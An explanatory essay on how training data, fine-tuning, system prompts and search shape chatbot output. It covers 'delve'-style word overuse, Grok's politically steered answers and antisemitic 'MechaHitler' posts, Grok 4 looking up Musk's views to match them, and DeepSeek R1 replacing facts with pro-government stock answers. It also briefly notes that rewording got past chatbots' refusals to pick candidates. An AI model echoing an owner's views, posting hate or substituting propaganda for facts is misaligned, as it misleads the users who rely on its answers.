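Chatbots overused certain words well before "goblin", and researchers have spent several years trying to explain the best-known example, "delve". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024. They excluded words whose rise had an obvious cause, such as "omicron", which spread because of the pandemic. They then had ChatGPT write its own versions of 10,000 older abstracts and kept the words it used significantly more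 often than the human authors had. This left 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore".

Juzek and Ward found no support for the simplest explanation, that ChatGPT had read these words often. The words were far rarer in physics and computing abstracts, Wikipedia and a collection of mostly news text than in ChatGPT's abstracts. They couldn't check ChatGPT's actual training data, which is secret. A collection of texts in different varieties of English also gave no support to the theory that "delve" comes from Nigerian English, by way of Nigerian workers who rated or wrote answers for AI companies. However, the collection has only about a million words for most varieties, which is small for studying uncommon words.

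Some evidence points to later training. The human and ChatGPT versions of the abstracts were about equally predictable to the base version of Llama 2, but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to the chat version. The two models have the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from fine-tuning or from training on human ratings, but this test can't show which, or whether the overused words were responsible.

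A later study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), had the base and chat versions of a newer Llama continue the same abstracts. The chat version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version, an increase of more than 8,300%. That percentage is unreliable because the base version used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words. The evidence for a broader pattern is stronger, because the chat version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of them were also significantly more common in its text than in the human originals.

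The researchers then tested whether human raters like such words. They paired abstracts of similar length on the same subject, one with many of the favoured words and one with few, and recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. In the 4,039 ratings that remained after quality checks, raters chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. For pairs that included "nuanced", the figure was 46.6%, possibly because readers had begun to find the word suspicious.

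A preference of 52.4% sounds too small to matter, but training can amplify it. Meta trained Llama 3 on preferences with a method called direct preference optimisation. In the idealised mathematics of that method, if raters prefer text A to text B with probability p, training changes the model's relative probability of writing them from the starting value π₀ to

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

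where β controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. With p = 0.524 and β = 0.1, A becomes 2.6 times as likely relative to B as it was before. With β = 0.02, it becomes about 120 times as likely. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, but the formula shows how raters could barely notice a preference that readers of the finished chatbot find glaring.

Automated raters have similar preferences. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models used 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers. They gave reward models pairs of answers that differed only in whether a sentence read "not X, but Y" or "Y, not X". Even when the context didn't call for a correction, three of the five reward models preferred "not X, but Y" in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. One of the others preferred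 the reverse order. In open models, both fine-tuning on example answers and preference training tended to make the construction more frequent, so rewards probably aren't the whole explanation.

The clearest evidence on training data comes from a study of stories written by models. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from different developers to write a story, with no further instructions, and collected 20,000 stories in total. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "keeper", and about half had a lighthouse. One of the models was an Olmo 3, whose training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. Only 3,053 (3.8%) of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contained any of the 11 words.

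This fits poorly with the counting argument, according to which a model will learn what its training text repeats most. The words did become more common in later stages, from 3.0% of stories in the fine-tuning examples to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data, and the later stages may have had a disproportionate effect. The prompts may also matter. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about existing characters, while the lighthouse stories are concentrated among generic tales, which are probably the closest match to a bare request for a story. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, towards the safest stories available, but they did not test this.

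Either way, a developer can't predict a model's habits just by counting words in its training data. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) similarly argues that training text gives models a tendency to use em dashes, and that later training determines how strongly it shows. Some companies' models use them heavily, while Meta's Llama doesn't use them at all. But some tics appear in models from nearly all developers. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with human writing and found "flickered" among the 120 most overused words in 98.5% of them.

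Developers can evidently remove a model's verbal tic, though another may take its place. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, asked successive OpenAI models to revise scientific abstracts and compared the odds of "delve" in the revised and original versions. The odds in the revised versions were about 380 times as high with GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 times with GPT-4-turbo and 40 times with GPT-4o. With GPT-5 they were 0.7 times as high, so the model used the word less than the human authors did. OpenAI first noticed the frequent use of "goblin" in the next version, GPT-5.1.

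By then people had picked up some of the chatbots' vocabulary. Yakura and colleagues estimate that "delve" was about 44% more common in unscripted science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release than it would otherwise have been, though it later fell below its expected level. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, compared news published in 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. The 20 words that a GPT model most overused in each language became 15.1% more frequent on average, while comparison words became 4.5% less frequent. Future models may train on such articles, which would create a second feedback loop. A developer who filtered out chatbot answers would still miss text that uses these words but was written by people.

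## Grok: attempts to change a chatbot's political answers

The spread of "goblin" in ChatGPT's vocabulary was an accident, but Elon Musk has deliberately tried to change what Grok asserts and what it favours. His company xAI launched the chatbot in November 2023, and according to Czopek (2025), a PolitiFact reporter, he envisions it as an alternative to chatbots that he considers left-leaning. Musk's control over Grok and his interest in its answers ought to make it a good test of whether training data can change a model's content, but xAI has also changed Grok's system prompt many times and has disclosed little about its training data. We therefore have to look for the cause of each change separately.

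### Complaints and a plan

Early on, the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained to Musk that Grok gave "woke" answers. Musk replied that the model had learned from the internet, which was "overrun with woke nonsense", according to TechCentral. If he was right, the way to change Grok's answers was to train it on different text.

The first publicly visible interventions were in the system prompt. According to VentureBeat, users found in early 2025 that xAI had instructed Grok 3 to avoid sources that named Musk or Donald Trump as significant spreaders of misinformation. In May 2025, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an "unauthorized change". The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* attributes the change to an employee who had added a warning on the subject to the prompt. xAI quickly stopped the behaviour,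 which is consistent with a prompt change because deleting a line takes minutes, while retraining a large model takes weeks.

In June, a user on X objected to Grok's answer that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly". Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. His complaint was at least partly about a factual claim, which The Decoder notes is supported by multiple studies.

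A few days later, on 21 June, Musk posted a much bigger plan to use the next Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors" and then retrain on the result (Axios, *Musk's thumb on history's scale*, 2025). X users answered his call for "divisive facts" with suggestions that included Holocaust denial. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk had dismissed from Twitter, told Axios that changing the training data would be "fairly expensive" but that she wouldn't put it past the company to try.

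The plan's size is one obstacle, because a model would have to read and regenerate trillions of tokens. Rewriting only the most prominent sources, such as Wikipedia, would take much less computation but leave most of the text unchanged.

The plan is also circular, because Grok would be correcting the corpus it had learned from. If it had learned false claims from the web, it would tend to keep them and might "correct" true ones. To prevent this, the developers would have to supply the right answers some other way, such as through a prompt, a list of approved sources or human editors. The corrections would then depend largely on those inputs rather than on the "advanced reasoning" Musk expected the model to use.

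### The prompt changes of July 2025

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI updated Grok's public instructions. According to Czopek, a new line told the chatbot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then praised Adolf Hitler as an effective leader, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt.

PC Gamer quotes two explanations from Musk. On a livestream he described Grok as "too compliant to user prompts", and he later blamed "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate it. Both explanations place the fault outside the training data. The timing supports him only on what triggered the posts, since they appeared soon after the new instruction.

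But the instruction didn't mention Hitler or Jews, so the hateful material must have come from Grok's weights, from users' messages or from posts that Grok retrieved. Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it aggregates probably both played a role, and notes that the training text includes posts from X. Emergent misalignment from earlier fine-tuning is another possibility, but outsiders can't check it.

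xAI kept changing the prompt. On 11 July it instructed Grok to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On 15 July it restored an older prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder. The company probably didn't regard that permission as the whole cause of the antisemitic posts, or it would hardly have brought it back within days.

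Grok 4, released the same month, had another problem. When asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, the model sometimes searched for Musk's views. According to an xAI explanation quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. But it had also learned that xAI made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said and tried to match it. xAI responded by adding another line to the prompt that required answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

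Here the value content came from search. Grok's habit of looking up Musk's opinions must have come from its weights, but the opinions themselves didn't need to be there, because Grok could read his latest posts. Search also exposed the newer model to an output from the earlier scandal that xAI had withdrawn. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it found a viral meme about "MechaHitler" on the web and gave that as its name, according to an xAI statement summarised by The Decoder (2025). If developers collect web pages about the meme for training, the output could reach the weights of later models too.

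### The same questions under different prompts

The New York Times measured the effect of the prompts by asking Grok the same 41 political questions with each one. xAI had been publishing the prompts, so reporters could attach them to the model that xAI sells to developers through its API (a connection for other software). The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

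The Decoder reports that by 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the prompt of 16 May, but under the prompt of 6 July it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Answers on social topics such as abortion and discrimination still leaned left overall, though some changed considerably. On 8 July Grok described the number of genders as "potentially infinite", but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and gave the number as two.

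This is the best causal evidence in the case. If xAI's API served the same model throughout, only the prompt varied, so the answers under one prompt serve as a control for the answers under another. The result shows that a few sentences in the prompt can change both the claims a model makes and the views it takes, at almost no cost.

The test also included "Unprompted Grok", a version xAI sells to businesses without the editorial instructions it uses on X. Its answers to the 41 questions were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. So in July 2025 Grok's weights, without the instructions, apparently still produced much the same political answers as its competitors' weights. Either the rewritten corpus didn't exist yet, or training on it had little effect.

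It's less clear why the social answers were harder to change. The Times took them as a sign of how little Musk could control through prompts. Training may have shaped those answers more strongly, or the instructions may have had little to do with them. An instruction to distrust the mainstream media is relevant to a claim about crime statistics, but not to a view on abortion.

### Looking for the rewritten corpus

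In September 2025, Musk described the rewriting as though it had begun. Telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* quotes him as saying on the All-In podcast that Grok examined pages from sources including Wikipedia, books and websites to identify what in each was true, partly true, false or missing. It would then rewrite the page to remove falsehoods, correct half-truths and add context. The article presents this as a plan to clean up Grok's training data.

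To show that it retrained Grok on rewritten text and that this worked, xAI would have to describe the rewritten corpus, name a model trained on it, and compare that model with one trained on the original text. There seems to be no public record of any of these. Later versions of Grok may well have trained on rewritten pages, since many developers now use synthetic text, but if they did, nobody outside the company knows how many pages Grok rewrote or what it changed.

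Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia, appeared in October 2025. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) describes it as written entirely by Grok, and Fortune (2025) connected it with Musk's remarks about rewriting pages. If xAI did rewrite its corpus, Grokipedia is probably the best available sample of what such rewriting produces.

*What did Elon change?* (2025), which compares Grokipedia with Wikipedia, suggests that the method changes emphasis and sourcing. It found that Grokipedia's entries on members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament tended to cite fewer high-quality sources than Wikipedia's and more low-quality ones. Grokipedia's entries on Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, and Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, also gave more prominence to alleged controversies. The study calls this pattern anecdotal because it looked closely at only a few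 entries. PolitiFact (2025) found it unclear whether a person or Grok corrects Grokipedia's errors.

Such a corpus could still influence a model, because even an entry that contains only true statements can lead a reader or a model to associate a politician with scandal. This differs from the correction of errors that Musk promised, and readers can't tell whether xAI has trained a model on Grokipedia.

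In August 2026, Musk told employees of SpaceX, which by then owned Grok, that the chatbot would also train on internal company data, including their own work, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026). This data might affect Grok's answers about rockets, but there is no sign yet that it has changed Grok's political answers.

### The versions of 2026

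Versions of Grok had already differed in tests that did not involve the prompts used on X. In November 2025, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) used xAI's API to ask models how credible they found an ethnonationalist statement. Grok 3 and Grok 4 scored it between 15 and 35, in line with most competing models, while two cheaper versions, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast, scored it between 70 and 75. In another round of tests, a variant of Grok 4.1 Fast that reasons before answering averaged 48.8, compared with 75.0 for the variant that doesn't. The cause of these differences is unknown. Different training is an obvious candidate, but the gap between the two variants shows that letting a model reason before it answers can also change its score substantially.

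When Grok 4.20 began to appear in early 2026, Musk promoted it as "BASED", internet slang for unapologetically frank. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) describes how Musk and other X users posted comparisons in which Grok gave a "non woke" answer and its competitors didn't. People choose such examples to make a point, so we can't infer from them how Grok usually answers or what had changed inside it.

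The Washington Post ran a more systematic test in June 2026. It asked six models political questions that researchers had designed, limited the answers to 30 words, and had a reporter record whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers, only right-leaning ones in 33% and both in 27%. For OpenAI's model, the figures were 80%, 3% and 17%.

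The evidence that Grok still leaned left is weak, because its lean amounts to roughly two answers. OpenAI's 3% corresponded to a single answer, which implies that there were about 30 questions. The contrast with OpenAI's model is much larger and more informative. On trans rights, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position that matched Musk's own, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that someone had intervened on that topic. This is plausible, but an intervention could have used a prompt, a reward signal or training examples, and the answers would look the same in each case.

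Another test placed the same model further right. Blaze Media's *Surprise! These top AI bots are politically left wing* (2026) reports that a hobbyist gave many chatbots the Political Compass, a quiz of 62 propositions, at least five times each. Of three recent Grok versions, Grok 4.3 scored furthest to the right and the newest, Grok 4.6, nearest to the centre. Blaze Media is a conservative outlet with its own interest in the subject, but the quiz is a larger problem. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, warns that such tests have their own calibration biases and that picking from fixed options has little in common with how people ordinarily use chatbots.

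In October 2026, Grok appeared to have moved a long way. The design studio Convovo, which the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh leads, asked models through their APIs to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 races in the American midterm elections. At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Parikh then repeated the test on 30 races with web search switched off. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports the results:

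| | Grok 4.7 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| With search, nearly 500 races | Republican in 92% of answers | Democrat in 97% of answers |
| Without search, 30 races | Democrat in 3, no choice in 27 | Democrat in 24, Republican in 1, no choice in 5 |

With search on, Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It searched more often for immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while OpenAI's model searched more often for healthcare and abortion. Parikh concluded that training had mostly set the OpenAI model's answer before it searched ("it's in the weights"), but that Grok's search terms and sources determined its answer.

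Switching search off showed that Grok's recommendations depended on it, but not that the weights are neutral. Grok searched for crime and not for healthcare, which could be a habit from training. It could also be the result of an instruction, since every request to Grok's API contained about 1,240 tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats*. Little can be inferred from 27 refusals about which candidate the model would favour if it did choose.

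The question was also unusual because it did not allow the models to hedge. The consumer versions of Grok and ChatGPT declined to recommend anyone when the researchers first asked them directly, though Parikh found that simple rewording got around these refusals.

### Grok as a fact-checker

There is better evidence on factual claims from people who use Grok on X. They can reply to any post with "@grok is this true?", and the chatbot answers in public. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected all such English-language requests to Grok and to Perplexity's competing bot between February and September 2025. The abstract reports 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported almost 1.4 million, and Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite 1,555,275, so the count has evidently varied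 between versions of the paper.

The bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On another 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. They disagreed less sharply on the remaining third.

To test the bots' accuracy, Renault and colleagues compared them with professional fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's bot agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The professionals agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time, which is a more sensible benchmark than 100%, but the bots still fell short of it by a statistically significant margin. Versions of Grok that the team used through the API agreed with the professionals more often, at a rate not significantly different from the professionals' agreement with each other.

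Wack and Warren cite numbers more favourable to Grok, apparently from a later version of the study. On 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, fairly close to the 59.3% rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other. The larger sample may have narrowed the gap, or the comparison may involve a different version of Grok.

Grok does less well when its ratings are compared with Community Notes, the X system that lets volunteers attach corrections to posts. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* reports that Grok and Perplexity usually agreed with notes that called a post misleading, but rated 21% to 28% of such posts as true.

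The partisan pattern is striking given Musk's aims. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties questioned posts by Republicans more often. Both bots were also more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, which Renault and colleagues note is consistent with earlier research that used professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people.

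Grok found more errors in Republicans' posts even though its audience leaned right and its owner wanted it to move right. This doesn't rule out bias, since the bots, the professionals and the panels might all share the same bias. The finding also covers only posts by Republicans and Democrats that users had chosen to question.

### Why Grok's answers resembled its competitors'

Grok is one of many models whose political answers Americans have rated as left-leaning. In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies, including xAI. For 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, written by a co-author of an assessment of models released by late summer 2025, reports that Americans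 judged Grok the most left-wing of all. Promptfoo, a software vendor, tested Grok 4 in *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* and instead placed it to the right of most competitors but still left of centre. Grok 4 was also harsher on Musk's own companies than any other model in the test, which would be surprising if it had been successfully trained to reflect his views.

The usual explanation is that chatbots converge because they share training text. Every large developer needs trillions of tokens and can get them only from the same public websites, books and papers. If the people who wrote that text lean left on average, or if quality filters favor kinds of writing that lean left, a model trained to predict the text will pick up the same lean. Competing models will then resemble one another even if their owners disagree. The Decoder suggests this as a likely reason for Grok's answers in the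 Washington Post test. If this explanation is correct, Musk's original diagnosis was right, and no prompt will change the default for long.

But shared text doesn't fully explain chatbots' political lean. The web contains opinions from across the political spectrum, and a freshly pretrained model can continue a socialist pamphlet or a conservative sermon equally well, so something else has to determine which view a chatbot expresses when a user asks about tax. Models that probably share much of their pretraining text also behave very differently. In the Post's test, Google's Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers, while OpenAI's model did so in 17%. Shared text may explain why few chatbots lean right by default, but the size of the lean must depend heavily on what developers do after pretraining.

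The Decoder also raises the possibility that Grok trained on other chatbots' outputs. This could happen on purpose or because the web is now full of them. Gudibande and colleagues found that fine-tuning LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers made them sound like ChatGPT. An answer's political framing might transfer along with its layout and tone, but no measurement shows that this happened to Grok.

Ordinary chat training is a more likely explanation. Developers teach models to be polite, to avoid insulting groups of people and to refuse certain requests, and raters may reward answers that sound considerate. On discrimination or gender, such answers often sound left-wing, which might be why Grok's social answers were slower to move than its economic ones. No one has tested this directly either, but later training can change a model's politics. Rozado cites studies in which fairly cheap fine-tuning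 on politically skewed text made a model left-leaning, moderate or right-leaning. If that works on Grok, xAI could have moved its answers further, but may not have tried hard enough or may have disliked the side effects.

Search can push a chatbot's answers in either direction. The philosopher Dan Williams argues that chatbots tend to converge on expert views, and in an essay summarised by Hvylya, he points out that Grok's verdicts roughly match those of professional fact-checkers when it can search. In the election test, search was associated with a strong preference for Republicans. What a model finds depends on its search terms and the sites it relies on, so search doesn't automatically bring it closer to expert opinion.

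It also fails when good sources don't exist yet. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab analysed about 130,000 posts during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Its report, *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), describes Grok's verifications as inaccurate and contradictory. Al-Monitor (2025) reports that Grok placed an airport in an AI-generated video in Beirut, Gaza and Tehran in different answers. Grok and Perplexity both confirmed a false rumour that China had sent military cargo planes to Iran, so chatbots can agree and still be wrong.

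The simplest explanation is that Musk disliked the facts on some questions. If studies find that right-wing attacks are deadlier, a model that reports those findings accurately will annoy him whatever its values are, and training it to answer otherwise would mean making it wrong about a subject that thousands of documents describe consistently. This could explain much of what Renault and colleagues found, but not answers on the death penalty or on whether to raise taxes on the rich, where people who agree on all the facts still disagree. Many tests of political bias mix factual questions with questions about values, which makes it hard to tell an accurate model from a partisan one.

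These explanations help account for Grok's resistance, but they also make it easy to overstate. More than half of its answers in the Times test changed, as did its position on trans rights. *No, Grok, No*, by thezvi, reproduces a July 2025 exchange in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. When the cause of a change is known, it was usually a prompt or a search, though training may explain other changes, such as those in the Fast versions. We can't infer from these cases how a model would respond to training on a thoroughly rewritten corpus, because no one has shown that xAI trained one that way.

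### When the answer changes

On election day in November 2025, an X account posted a screenshot in which Grok had chosen only Democrats on a sample Virginia ballot. PJ Media's *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025) describes a conservative commentator's attempt to reproduce the result. Grok wouldn't recommend a particular candidate for Virginia or New York, but it did recommend a yes vote on a Democratic redistricting measure in California. A reporter who asked Grok about its February 2026 answer on "stolen land" also could not reproduce that answer. Eleven months after the election, a newer Grok was choosing Republicans in 92% of its answers.

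A screenshot of a chatbot's answer can be genuine even if others can't reproduce it. Chatbots usually generate their words partly at random, and the prompt, the search results or the model may have changed in the meantime. If Grok gives a certain answer once in every 20 attempts, about 50 of every 1,000 people who ask will get it, and any of them can post a genuine screenshot. A reporter who then asks five times has a 77% chance of never seeing it. Neither the screenshot nor the reporter's five attempts would establish how Grok usually answers.

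For someone who wants to know whether a post is true, this matters more than Grok's average position. In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading chatbots' fact-checks shifted the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

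Readers can best protect themselves by reading the evidence behind a verdict, but Grok often doesn't supply it. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests for verification from January and February 2026. Of the answers they recovered, 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. For about seven in ten of these answers, a reader who doubted Grok's verdict would have had to look up the claim elsewhere.

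## DeepSeek and the effect of state censorship on training data

Outsiders mostly tested Grok through xAI's own services, so they often had to guess whether an answer came from training, a prompt or a search. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run R1 without the company's website, which makes it easier to check where an answer came from.

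DeepSeek's R1 avoids many questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek may have trained it to do so, but the Chinese government could also have influenced the model indirectly, by controlling what people publish online. Developers everywhere train models on text from the web, so this indirect influence could reach American models too.

### Weights and filters

A chatbot on a company's website may refuse to answer a question about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 for several reasons, which all look the same to the user. The company's software may have blocked the question before the model received it or deleted the model's answer, or the model may have written the refusal itself because of its training.

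Running the published weights on a private computer removes the company's filters and system prompt. If the model then answers a question it refused on the company's service, the refusal came from the service, and if it still refuses, the cause is in the weights.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that R1 censors its answers even when it runs locally. They believe it was the first model to do this, since researchers had previously seen such behaviour mainly in web-based chatbots. The local test doesn't show how much more DeepSeek's website blocks.

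### Official answers and refusals

Almost every chatbot refuses harmful requests, so to isolate R1's censorship, Naseh and colleagues needed questions that R1 avoids and other models answer. They rejected an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, many of which were harmful requests. They instead took topics from an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, collected questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter, and had GPT-4o write more. They dropped any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe and, from the rest, kept those that R1 censored, which left about 10,030 prompts in English.

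R1 openly refused only 2.7% of the prompts. For the other 97.3%, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. When asked about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China "since ancient times" and that reunification would surely come, without mentioning any date, party or event in the movement's history. Because the team selected the prompts for being censored, these percentages describe the form of R1's censorship and not how often it occurs.

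The stock answers may mislead users more than the refusals do, because they replace the missing facts with a political claim. A user who gets a refusal can at least see that something is missing.

R1's lean also appears on broader questions. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the same political questions to R1 and GPT-4o in English and Chinese, and had GPT-4o judge which answer was more favourable to the country concerned. R1's answer was the more favourable one for 99% of the prompts about China. R1 was also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, while GPT-4o was more favourable to the United States, Britain and Germany. The two models differ in almost every part of their training, so this comparison can't show what caused the gap.

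DeepSeek-R1-70B, a smaller model, allows a better comparison because DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 to imitate R1, so it shares Llama's pretraining. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched both models for subjects they refuse to discuss. Llama answered questions about Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system, and DeepSeek's version refused. The difference must therefore come from DeepSeek's fine-tuning, but Rager and colleagues caution that their method can't show whether a developer intended a refusal or the model generalised it from other training.

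Like the full R1, the smaller model usually skipped its reasoning when it refused to answer, but it also skipped it before some short, harmless answers. When the team forced it to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. So the missing reasoning is a sign of censorship but not its main cause.

These audits date from early 2025, so they don't show how DeepSeek's later models behave.

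### State media in the training text

Waight and colleagues studied the less direct route, through the text that governments put on the web. They began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contained 530,694 articles, printed in party and commercial newspapers between 2012 and 2022, that an earlier project had traced to scripts from the Chinese central government. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

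The team searched for this material in CulturaX, a public training corpus made from web pages, which has about 189 million documents in Chinese. They compared documents by the five-word sequences they had in common. If a_g is the number of times the sequence g occurs in document a, and b_g the number of times it occurs in document b, their similarity is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_g a_g b_g}{\sqrt{\sum_g a_g^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_g b_g^2}}$$

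The team counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two documents with 500 different sequences each would reach this score if they shared 100. A web page that copied an entire article would reach it even if the page were 25 times as long as the article, which is useful because web pages often contain menus, advertisements and other stories. To check the threshold, two research assistants read pairs of documents that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% of the pairs involved copying from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

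About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus, matched state-coordinated text. That is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. In a fairer comparison, the team searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, and state-coordinated text still had 12 times as many matches. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched state-coordinated text ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%.

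Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other websites had copied or reused the text. A developer who blocked those sites to remove state media would miss about 88% of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the team looked for traces of it in the companies' models. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. It is more likely that the models memorised the state phrases than that they guessed the endings from the formulaic style of official language, because the team estimated that these phrases were less predictable than the common ones.

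### Training a model on scripted news

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, using the version with 13 billion parameters. They chose it partly because it had seen very little Chinese, and so probably almost no Chinese state media. They trained three copies, each on up to 64,000 documents in Chinese:

- One copy trained on the scripted news articles.
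- Another trained on articles from state-controlled media that the government hadn't scripted, matched to the scripted ones by topic, date and length.
- The last trained on ordinary CulturaX documents of similar length, excluding state-coordinated text.

The team saved each copy after every 6,400 documents and gave all the saved versions the same chat training in English. They then asked these versions 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from the original Llama 2, which had received only the chat training.

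After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web text both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country.

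The experiment is well designed because the copies had the same starting point and later training, with no search tool or filters, so the added text must explain the differences between them. The matched articles are especially useful because they make it unlikely that scripted news had a larger effect only because it covered different events. The effect also extended to other languages, most strongly to those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese.

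The result suggests that a model picks up claims from new text as well as tone. The model gave different answers to direct questions about the political system, even though it had trained on news articles. Some of the change may be in vocabulary, since official phrases such as "people's democracy" sound favourable in themselves. But a model that goes from calling China an autocracy to calling it a democracy has also changed its claim.

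The counting argument may explain why this worked. Unlike an ordinary dataset, scripted news repeats the same political claims in similar words across thousands of articles, so a model is trained on the claims about as often as on the tone. Waight and colleagues similarly expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in the training data and mostly confined to one country.

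The experiment is less informative about the size of the effect in commercial models. Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little other Chinese text, and the added documents came all together, just before its chat training. CulturaX contains about 60 other Chinese documents for every one that matches state-coordinated media, and a commercial model is trained on them mixed together. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training.

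The 80% figure also measures only how often the answers moved, so a model whose answers all became very slightly warmer towards Beijing would score 100%. The team only added text, but censors also delete criticism, and the experiment doesn't show how a model would have answered if the deleted articles had stayed online.

### The same question in two languages

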